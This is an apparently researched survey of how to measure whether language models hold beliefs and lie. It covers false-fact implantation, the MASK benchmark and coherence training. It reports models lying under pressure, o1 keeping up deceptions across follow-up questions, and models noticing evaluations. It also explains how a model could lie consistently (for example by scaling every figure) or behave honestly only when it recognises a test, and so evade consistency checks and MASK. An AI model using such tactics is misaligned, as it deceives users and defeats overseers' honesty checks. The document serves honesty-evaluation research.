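The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were invented events set after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were false events set before then, technical falsehoods such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and contradictions of basic knowledge such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

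Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a fact. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to convince the model of the fact, and they kept the most effective set. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the parameters that link a subject to an attribute, such as cakes to an oven temperature. For document training, they generated 40,000 news articles, textbook pages and other documents that treated the fact as true, and trained the model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

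| Property | Test | Prompting | Weight editing | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it | Mostly passed | Mostly failed | Mostly passed |
| Robustness | Warnings, requests to find the error, and a four-turn debate | Often gave way | Failed | Held, except for some of the most absurd facts |
| Internal representation | Whether the model's internal activity resembles its activity for true statements | Mostly did | Mostly didn't | Mostly did |

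One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear cases.

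To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. This greatly weakened the prompted beliefs but had only a small effect on the beliefs from document training. Giving the model more time to think also made little difference. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B with six facts, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs.

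For the third property, the researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true or a false statement. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers also trained the probes on other implanted facts, both true and false. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed every document-trained event from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before it. When a probe classifies a statement as false, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the generated documents had quirks a probe could detect, such as many words expressing surprise.

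### Which of these tests compare formats?

The closest match to a paired test compares a model's answers to ordinary questions with its criticism of a text. The model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but it correctly rejected the law when the researchers asked it to find what was false in a passage about it. The two responses contradict each other. However, asking the model to find an error implies that there is one, which a neutral pair of questions would not do.

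The estimates are a looser match because no identity links a bakery's maintenance budget to its oven temperature. The budget also depends on wages, the number of ovens and much else, so an odd estimate is only weak evidence about the belief. The debates and warnings challenge an answer rather than asking for it in another form, and the probes don't use answers at all.

A further experiment by Slocum and colleagues gives the best reason to think that comparing formats could reveal a shallow belief. They kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts generated them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Using more prompts barely changed the model's answers to direct questions, but the model used the fact much more often when answering indirect ones. Direct questions alone would not have shown whether the model could use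 the fact or only repeat it.

However, prompted beliefs often collapsed under pressure, even though they carried over to related tasks about as well as beliefs from document training. A belief can therefore show one sign of shallowness without the others, and a gap might predict only one of them.

On most of the tests, the facts that were least plausible to the model beforehand were the hardest to implant. If the same facts also produced the most contradictions between formats, what the model had learned earlier could explain both the contradictions and the collapses. A researcher would have to account for this before treating one as a sign of the other.

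### Updating on evidence

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) ran what amounts to a paired test. They also tested how models act and how well they resist challenge. The study used seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the paired test, each model saw some of a patient's measurements and gave a probability of diabetes. It then saw the remaining measurements and gave a second probability. The researchers also asked how likely the remaining measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if the patient didn't. Bayes' rule combines these two answers with the first probability to give a derived probability, which should equal the second probability the model gave.

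Suppose a model starts at 30%, then learns that the patient has a high glucose reading. It thinks that 60% of people with diabetes would have such a reading, and 20% of people without it. The derived probability is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56

If the model's direct answer is 85%, the gap is 29 percentage points.

Direct and derived probabilities differed by up to 30% on average. The mean squared difference ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most coherent model, to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every model except GPT-4o, the direct answer also predicted the actual diagnosis less accurately than the derived one. It was even less accurate than the model's first answer, which was based on less information.

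These probabilities came from the token probabilities for a one-letter reply, T or F, because the models often refused to state a probability of diabetes. They may differ from the numbers the models would have stated. The questions about likelihood are also unusual, and a model could answer them badly even if it had a sensible view of the patient.

### Bets and challenges

To test whether models act on their stated probabilities, Pal and colleagues asked them for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the market's probability is 45%, and against it if the market's probability is 75%. Most of the models could apply this rule in simple cases such as a fair coin toss.

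On the real questions, each model bet on the side its own probability favored in at most 79% of cases, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly bet on the other side. The errors weren't random, because when the researchers ran the test with two different goals, the directions of each model's bets under the two had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9. Each model's bets under one goal matched its bets under the other much better than they matched its stated beliefs.

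Substitution could produce this pattern. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market price implies 85%, the model should bet against the event. A model that instead answered the easier question of whether the event is likely would consistently bet on it. A researcher could check this by comparing cases where the likelier outcome is a good bet with cases where it is overpriced.

A mismatch between a probability and an action may also reflect an unusual goal, such as a dislike of betting. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that works without knowing the model's goal. If the model acts on the probability it states, then its action shouldn't help predict the outcome once we know that probability. Suppose a model states a 60% chance of rain on many days. It rains on 80% of the days when the model recommends an umbrella, and on 40% of the other days. The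 model's recommendations must then use information that its stated probability leaves out.

Pal and colleagues also told the models that their answers were wrong, and checked whether they defended their confident answers more often than their doubtful ones. A score of 1 means they always did, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The score could depend heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On a set of short factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when they measured confidence with token probabilities, but 0.64 when they measured it by repeating the question.

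Pal and colleagues measured gaps between direct and derived probabilities, action, and resistance to challenge in the same seven models. They compared each measure with accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its success rate, but not with the other two measures. Their figures show no sign of a simple link among the three. Llama had the smallest gaps, but its average score for defending its confident answers, based on token probabilities, was the lowest, at 0.04. Seven models tested on different tasks are too few to establish whether the measures are related, and a comparison between models can't show which of a single model's beliefs are shallow.

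More capable models seem to act more consistently. Smolin and Wilder found that many models needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Those models also came closer to acting on the probabilities they stated, but they did not always behave as if they had first worked out the stated number and then applied the rule in the prompt.

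### "Superficial belief"

Freedman and Toni use the term "superficial belief" for a pattern in a model's choices. The term comes from the view that belief is a matter of outward behavior, whatever happens inside the system. A superficial belief in this sense can still be stable, general and hard to change, so the term does not mean the same as "shallow belief".

The test described earlier compared the attribute a model named as most important in each new choice with the one inferred from its past choices. The inference uses a regression that gives each attribute a weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 per level and safety has a weight of 0.9 per level. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise the same. The regression predicts that the model will choose drug B, by 1.8 to 1.2, with safety as the deciding attribute. If the model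 chooses B but names efficacy, its explanation doesn't match the pattern in its choices.

Some of these mismatches are unimportant, because two attributes can matter almost equally. The named attribute differed from the inferred one 42% of the time when the top two contributions were close, and 11% of the time when they were far apart.

Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the attribute inferred from a model's past choices differed from the one the model named, and removed one attribute at a time to see which had more influence. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36%. The models' explanations were therefore somewhat informative, but the pattern in their past choices was a better guide.

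Freedman and Toni also derived choices from separate ratings. In a new conversation, they had the model rate how decisive each attribute was, then added up the ratings in favor of each option. When they varied the order of the options and attributes, these derived choices agreed with each other 84% of the time, compared with 73% for direct choices. Yet the most common derived choice matched the regression's prediction in only 74% of problems, compared with 87% for the most common direct choice. This comparison is biased toward direct choices, because Freedman and Toni had fitted the regression to them. Still, it shows why a researcher shouldn't assume that the steadier of two answers guides the model's behavior.

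### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

A model can be equally confident of two claims while holding one less securely. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile because the model hasn't ruled out a conflicting claim.

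They measure the stability of a belief P by combining it with every other statement x that the model accepts or leaves open:

stability of P = (number of statements x for which P stays above the belief threshold, given x) / (number of statements x)

If there are 200 such statements and the model would still believe P given 176 of them, the stability is 0.88. Dies and colleagues feed the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and use probes to estimate from its internal activity, rather than its answers, whether it treats them as true. The threshold is the lowest probability among the statements that the probe classifies as believed.

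Across 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The absolute stability values depend on the type of probe and on how the researchers estimate the conditional probabilities, so they are less informative than the rankings.

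Dies and colleagues then checked whether stability predicted behavior. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, challenged the model three times about each, and recorded how much its probability for its original answer moved. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge, and the 95% interval was above zero in just 11 combinations. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident under challenge would appear less resilient.

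Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found a larger effect with ordinary questions. They took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30 and added misleading context, which reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. Answering consistently therefore didn't guarantee that the model would keep its answer.

For each fact, they also wrote roughly eight related questions, covering what the model would need to know first, consequences of the fact, and associated topics. They scored each fact by multiplying the model's accuracy on the original question by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the related questions. They then compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring facts among those that the model had initially answered correctly every time. The next table shows how far accuracy fell when the model saw other simulated speakers give or hint at a wrong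 answer.

| Model | Highest-scoring 35% of facts | Lowest-scoring 35% of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a gap predicts collapse. However, the score measures whether the related answers are correct, not whether they agree with the original one. A model that knows a lot about a mathematician will answer more of the related questions correctly and may also be harder to mislead about the mathematician's career. The result shows that isolated knowledge is fragile, but not that contradictory answers are a sign of fragility, since a model can know little about a subject without contradicting itself.

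### Two readings of a gap

Suppose a model puts unemployment at 4.4% last year and 4.0% now, but answers that it has risen, and the contradiction persists when the questions are repeated and reworded. The model may believe unemployment has fallen but fail to use that belief when asked about the change. Or it may have no single belief about the trend, only one answer for questions about figures and a different one for questions about change.

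In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements, each a matter of degree, for an internal state to count as belief-like. It should be mostly accurate where we expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that two phrasings of the same claim get the same verdict. It should be uniform, so that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output.

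If the model in the example holds a belief that it doesn't always use, the problem is with use. A state that represents the fall in unemployment guides most of the model's behavior but doesn't control its answer to one kind of question. If the model has no single belief, the problem is with coherence and perhaps uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for a model that tracks the truth piecemeal, with different internal states for different kinds of statement. They say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. As weak evidence that this happens, they cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that models represented truth somewhat differently for positive and negative statements about cities.

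A contradiction between two answers fits both readings, so a researcher has to look at the rest of the model's behavior.

| Test | If the model holds a belief but doesn't always use it | If there is no single belief |
|---|---|---|
| Set many related tasks | Nearly all follow the same answer | Tasks about figures follow one answer and tasks about change follow the other |
| Ask the model to check its work | It usually corrects the same answer | It changes either answer, with no clear pattern |
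| Challenge each answer | It defends one and gives up the other | It defends both, or gives up both |
| Alter the internal state behind the figures | Charts, forecasts and advice all change to match | Only the stated figures change |

The last test is the most informative, because it changes the suspected belief directly. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If altering the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" makes the model recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence the model was using that state. Training on documents could provide a similar test without access to the model's internal activity. A researcher could teach a model a new figure for last year's unemployment in documents that never mention a change, then see how far the effect spreads to the model's other answers.

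Some existing results seem to fit one reading better than the other, but none is decisive. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a simulated grid walked into a wall, even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked. That looks like an unused belief, but to be sure, we would need to know whether the model took the wall into account elsewhere, such as when planning a route. The bets in Pal and colleagues' study look more like a separate set of answers, since they were consistent with each other but not with the stated probabilities, though a single shortcut used only for betting could have the same effect.

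The two readings are also the ends of a scale. If belief is a disposition, whether a model believes an answer depends on how much of its behavior that answer can explain. A model whose charts, forecasts and advice all show falling unemployment believes that unemployment has fallen, even if it answers one type of question inconsistently. As more of its behavior fits the other answer, it becomes less useful to say that the model believes either.

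### Following up a flagged item

When a paired test finds a persistent gap, four further tests can show whether the belief is shallow in other ways.

1. **Set related tasks.** In separate conversations, ask for things that depend on the answer without mentioning it, such as a chart of unemployment over the past two years or a forecast for next year. Use several tasks, because each one also depends on other assumptions.

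2. **Challenge both answers.** Say that the answer is wrong without suggesting another one. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that when a user disagrees about a short factual answer, the alternative that the user supplies has almost all the effect. Keep the rest of the wording fixed too. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers 54.7% of the time when a request for a concise reply came with the challenge, but 42.8% when the request came with the original question. It also helps to record whether the first answer was correct. As *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out, a model may give way because it yields to pressure or because it never knew the answer.

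3. **Ask for a decision.** Choose one where the two answers recommend opposite actions and the goal is clear. For example, offer the model a contract for $50 that pays $100 if unemployment is lower than a year ago. Then offer one that pays if unemployment is higher, so that a general liking for contracts doesn't look like a belief.

4. **Test items without a gap.** Run the same tests on items where the direct and derived answers agree. Match them with the flagged items on how accurate the levels are and how confident the model is, as Dies and colleagues did for probability. If both groups fail equally often, the gap says nothing about the other signs of shallowness.

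Running the fourth test on enough items would also show whether gaps predict shallow beliefs in general. If the model changed its answer when challenged on 45% of flagged items and 30% of matched items, a researcher would need about 160 items in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

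## Why agreement between answers does not show honesty

A model whose direct and derived answers always agree could still be lying. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false. Ren and colleagues also require that the speaker intend the listener to accept it as true, which excludes fiction and open role-play. Coherence depends only on how the model's answers relate to one another, so it doesn't show whether the model believes them.

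Suppose a model handles complaints for an airline and has read records showing 40 complaints in May and 52 in June. In three separate conversations, people ask it for the May total, the June total, and whether complaints rose or fell.

| Model | May | June | Change | Reason for the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent and honest | 40 | 52 | Rose | It reports what it believes |
| Incoherent and honest | 40 | 52 | Fell | It thinks 52 is low for an airline and sincerely answers "fell" |
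| Coherent and dishonest | 40 | 31 | Fell | It hides the rise and changes the June total to match |
| Incoherent and dishonest | 40 | 52 | Fell | It hides the rise but leaves the totals alone |

The two incoherent models give the same answers as each other, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which one is mistaken and which is lying. The coherent liar's answers have no gap between them, so someone would need the records to catch it.

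Honest answers can contradict one another even when the speaker has made no mistake. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the speaker considers most probable. Suppose a model gives each of two flights an independent 60% chance of being late, so the chance that both are late is 36%. Its honest answers are that the first flight will be late, that the second will be late, and that they won't both be late. These answers can't all be true, although the probabilities behind them are coherent. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers avoids this problem.

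### Why a false story is harder to tell in pieces

There is still a reasonable case for using paired questions to look for lies. The model only has to change one word to hide the rise in complaints when asked about it directly. It has to change one or both totals by more than 12 in all to make them imply a fall, and someone may check the false figures. Comerford and Soll expected separate ratings to discourage partisan cheerleading for much the same reason.

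A false story becomes harder to keep consistent as more questions are asked. If the true weekly figures for June are 10, 14, 12 and 16, a model that gives a total of 31 instead of 52 also needs false weekly figures that add up to 31. If the model picks a new total at random from ten plausible ones in every conversation, two conversations would produce the same total one time in ten, and three would do so one time in a hundred.

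But instead of improvising, the model could follow a rule, such as reporting 60% of every true figure for June. The weekly figures would come out as 6, 8, 7 and 10 after rounding, and the total as 31. The answers would agree even if the model gave each one in a separate conversation and remembered none of the others. Unlike a person who lies to several people, a model doesn't have to keep track of what it told each one, because it starts each conversation with the same parameters and often the same instructions, so it can arrive at the same false answer each time.

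The argument also assumes that a consistent set of false figures is hard to work out, which isn't true for a model that can do arithmetic. It further assumes that the speaker doesn't realize what the separate questions are for. A model that recognized a test could answer honestly throughout it and lie only in real use. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published by Grok's developer xAI, reports that in an automated audit the model mentioned about 9% of the time that it might be in an evaluation. xAI points out that this "does not rule out unverbalized awareness".

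### How often models kept to a false answer

In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently some earlier models stuck to their false answers. The questions covered trivia, translation and arithmetic. They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong but the model could normally answer that question correctly. After a deceptive answer, they gave the model an unrelated task, then asked a follow-up question that either reworded the original or built on the false answer.

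OpenAI's o1 deceived again in 91% of the follow-ups, and 75% of those second answers were consistent with the first, so it deceived consistently about 69% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B deceived again in only 7% to 8% of the follow-ups, and between 47% and 59% of those answers were consistent with the first, so they deceived consistently at most 5% of the time. When GPT-4o deceived twice, up to 88% of its second answers were consistent with the first.

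A follow-up question would have exposed nearly all the false answers from Gemini and Llama, but less than a third of those from o1. These rates are out of date, since all the models are far behind current ones. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the weaker results came from difficulty combining several steps of reasoning. If so, newer models should stay consistent more often. However, the tested models could see their first answer when they gave the second, and asking the questions in separate conversations would remove that help.

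### MASK compares answers with and without pressure

The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in March 2025, compares what a model asserts when it has a reason to lie with what it answers when it has none. It can therefore detect a lie even if the model makes no mistakes in telling it. The paired questions in a coherence test, by contrast, usually differ in form but put the same pressure on the model.

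The benchmark contains 1,500 scenarios in which honesty conflicts with another goal. Each scenario concerns a checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers record what the model asserts under pressure. In most scenarios, they also ask a neutral question about the claim three times in separate prompts. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two questions about related details. Another language model then identifies the answer each reply gives, and a program compares the answers. This automated process matched the researchers' labels on 86.4% of 150 hand-labeled examples.

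Consistent answers are a condition for applying the MASK test, not evidence that the model passed it. Suppose a model always answers under neutral questioning that poverty was above 5%. If it asserts the opposite under pressure, MASK counts that as a lie. If its neutral answers conflicted instead, MASK would record "no belief", and a false statement under pressure couldn't count as a lie. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that honesty is "operationally undefined" when researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true.

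The next table gives results for six of the models. "Neither" covers evasive replies, refusals and cases with no consistent belief. The last column gives lies as a share of the cases that MASK classified as honest or lying.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
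| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest lie rate of any model tested, but it was not the most honest, because it told the truth in only 13.9% of cases. In most cases, it failed to give a clear statement or a stable belief to compare it with. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar lie rates, but Claude was openly honest more than twice as often.

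This also complicates the finding that models trained with more computing power lied more. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, so more of their false statements could qualify as lies. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases with no belief, the relationship weakened but didn't disappear. They also used a stricter measure that counted a model as lying if it lied at least once in ten attempts at a scenario. On that measure, GPT-4o's lie rate rose to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to 42.1%. When the researchers left out the no-belief cases, this stricter measure was no longer related to computing power.

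To check whether MASK detects lying, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether its statements had been true, using a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with MASK's classification in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classified as honest or lying. This is decent support for MASK, but a model that lied in its first answer might also lie in the follow-up.

### Lower lie rates in newer models

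Companies have since reported much better results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic safety document, gives MASK honesty rates of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. xAI reported a lie rate of 27% for Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives lie rates of 1.90% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but these come from another version of MASK with different scoring rules.

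xAI's newer version, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This fits the definition of lying better, because the original MASK treats the scenario as enough to show that the model intends to mislead. But we can't compare the 1.90% with the earlier 27%, since some unknown part of the difference comes from the new rule. The rule also requires judging what is obvious. If a model writes a false press release as a company's spokesperson, the person who asked for it may recognize the role-play, but its readers won't.

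A lower lie rate isn't always a sign of more honesty, even when the scoring stays the same. A model can reduce its rate in four ways:

- It can tell the truth under pressure.
- It can avoid making a clear statement.
- It can give conflicting answers to the neutral questions, so that it has no belief on record.
- It can give the false answer to the neutral questions as well, so that the two match.

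Only the first makes the model's assertions more honest. The last would be the most worrying, because MASK would score a model as honest if its lies were consistent across all its answers. Companies should therefore report the share of honest answers alongside the lie rate. They should also check the neutral answers against the facts, because a model's measured accuracy would fall if more of these answers became false.

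This matters because developers now train against dishonesty and use honesty scores in release decisions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced deception. For Grok 4.20, xAI had another model check for harmful behavior during training and lowered the reward when it found any. xAI had also set a maximum lie rate of 50% as a safety threshold. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called that limit far too loose and noted that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that the model was for coding and that it didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

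### Training models to agree with themselves

Some researchers want to train models directly for coherence. One advantage is that this training, like the consistency checks on forecasts, doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the arbitrage profit from a model's stated probabilities as a penalty, and adds similar penalties for inconsistent choices. For example, a model might buy basket A when basket B would have cost less, then buy B on another day when A would have cost less. No stable preference explains both purchases. If training drove all the penalties to zero, the model's answers would be consistent with a single set of beliefs and preferences.

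The proposal doesn't include a training run, but Andrews cites earlier studies in which training made models more coherent. In one, rewarding accurate forecasts reduced contradictions even though the training didn't target them. He also says that "coherence is not enough", because the beliefs and preferences that fit the answers could be arbitrary. Forecasts that give every event a probability of 0 or 1 can also be coherent.

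Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and checking coherence only within that role, since answers given in different roles may not have to agree. This matters for honesty because a model could then learn to tell one consistent story as an airline's spokesperson and another as a neutral assistant, without being penalized for the difference between them, which is what MASK tests for.

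In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They first asked each model five times for the probability of an event given some evidence, and averaged the answers. Then they presented the same evidence with a decision attached and asked for both the probability and an action.

In one case, a student has passed none of their courses and a college must decide whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the chance that the student will drop out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. A model can go wrong by stating a different probability once it sees the costs, or by choosing an action that doesn't follow from the probability it states.

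When the untrained models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Mentioning the costs also shifted their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. Yamin and colleagues then trained them to repeat their original probability and choose the action that followed from it. This reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points and led to fewer decision errors, but 16% to 43% of decisions were still wrong when the costs were presented in a form not used in training. Training with written reasoning worked better, and in three of the models the error rate fell below 2% for familiar kinds of problem.

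This training partly resembles honesty training, because it teaches a model to give the same probability whether or not something is at stake. But it trains the model to match its own earlier answer, so a model that had understated the risk when the researchers first asked would have learned to keep understating it. Yamin and colleagues therefore say that their measures "certify coherence rather than accuracy".

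### Scientist AI and the cost of coordinated lies

LawZero's Scientist AI is a more ambitious plan that aims to make honesty come from how the system learns. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data would separate facts from claims. If a website asserts that a drug is safe, the system would learn that the website made the claim and separately estimate whether the claim is true. A second component would propose possible explanations, and training would penalize inconsistent probabilities among them.

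Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean that an answer depends only on the evidence, the system's starting assumptions and the limits of its model, and not on what the answer would bring about. Training would therefore never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. They argue that a harmful system would have to underestimate danger in many answers at once, in a coordinated way, and that training is unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident. Their main result has the form

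chance of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous systems among all those with about the same training error, before training favors any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

This is a more careful version of the argument that lies are hard to coordinate. It relies on the system having had no incentive to lie, as well as on the difficulty of lying consistently. But the paper doesn't report a trained system or measured values for C and R, so the bound's usefulness depends on the argument that both are small.

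Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the plan, which is that a system might contain an internal process that steers the system's most important answers while giving coherent explanations. They argue that this steering would either show up in the explanations or require the kind of coordinated error that their result makes unlikely. They don't claim to have fully solved the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

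Suppose developers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies score perfectly during training and differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training evaluates models only on behavior, and nothing else favors one capable model over another, it may produce the model that imitates the engineer, even when every label is right. They say that their results also apply to Scientist AI.

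If the engineer's judgments are coherent, the imitator's answers will be too, so a coherence penalty won't favor the honest model. Coherence training has some value when the engineer contradicts themselves, because a model that copied them exactly would incur a penalty. But the model could avoid that penalty by learning a consistent version of the engineer's opinions, which still wouldn't be its own beliefs.

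### What agreement shows after training

Agreement is evidence of honesty only to the extent that honest answers agree more often than dishonest ones. Suppose that 80% of a model's reports are honest. Before coherence training, 90% of its honest reports and 40% of its dishonest ones pass the paired test. After training, 99% of the honest reports and 95% of the dishonest ones pass. The next table shows the chance that a report is honest if it passes and if it fails.

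| Stage | If the answers agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% |
| After training | 81% | 44% |

With these invented numbers, agreement after training barely raises the chance that a report is honest above the original 80%, because dishonest reports agree nearly as often as honest ones. Disagreement is still about as strong a warning sign as before, but it now appears in only 5% of dishonest reports instead of 60%.

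Agreement would be more informative if it extended to situations unlike those in training, because the models that Yamin and colleagues trained still made many errors when the costs came in an unfamiliar form. If a model's answers agree everywhere, including in its plans and forecasts, that is some evidence that it has a stable belief.

Even then, the belief could be false, like the false facts Slocum and colleagues implanted. A model could also behave consistently in every situation a researcher has tried, yet answer differently in one that rewards it for lying or for telling the truth. So the trained model's agreement is evidence of how stable its answers are under the tested conditions, but little evidence of whether they are sincere.

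### Using a gap in an honesty inquiry

A gap is a reason to investigate. The investigator then needs evidence that would look different if the model were lying than if it had made an honest mistake. In the airline example, the investigator can start with the complaint records. If they show 40 and 52, and the model reports both totals correctly when asked, then missing figures don't explain why it said "fell", though it may still have failed to compare them.

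The direction of the gaps can help separate a mistake from a slant. Suppose an investigator asks about 200 figures and finds 30 gaps, 21 of which favor the airline. If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least 21 would favor the airline only about 2% of the time. But the model might be using an innocent shortcut that happens to favor the airline, such as treating low numbers as falling ones. The investigator can test for this by repeating the questions with the model working for a passengers' group that wants to show a rise. If the model's errors on the same figures now favor the group, a shortcut that depends only on the numbers can't be the cause.

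Such a result would show that the model's answers depend on who benefits from them, but not whether the model was lying or had been persuaded by its instructions. Asking about the same figures with no client, as in MASK, gives a better idea of what the model believes. The investigator can also add an instruction to be honest. When Ren and colleagues did this, honesty scores rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 for Llama 2 13B, although both models still lied. If the instruction closes the gap, that suggests the model had the right answer available, but the instruction may also have made the model check its work.

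Evidence from inside the model could help decide between these explanations. If a probe that works well on similar statements classifies "complaints fell" as false while the model is asserting it, that is evidence that the model is lying, though such probes also make mistakes. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues covers training that judges only behavior, so it does not rule out methods that use internal evidence. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such evidence in training to reward honesty. An investigator might prefer to keep at least one internal test out of training, since a model that has learned to satisfy a test may pass it without being honest.

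An investigation that followed up only disagreements between answers would miss every lie the model told consistently. Investigators should therefore also check a random sample of the matching answers against the records. If they check 50 and find no false ones, the share of false answers among all matching answers could still be as high as about 6%.
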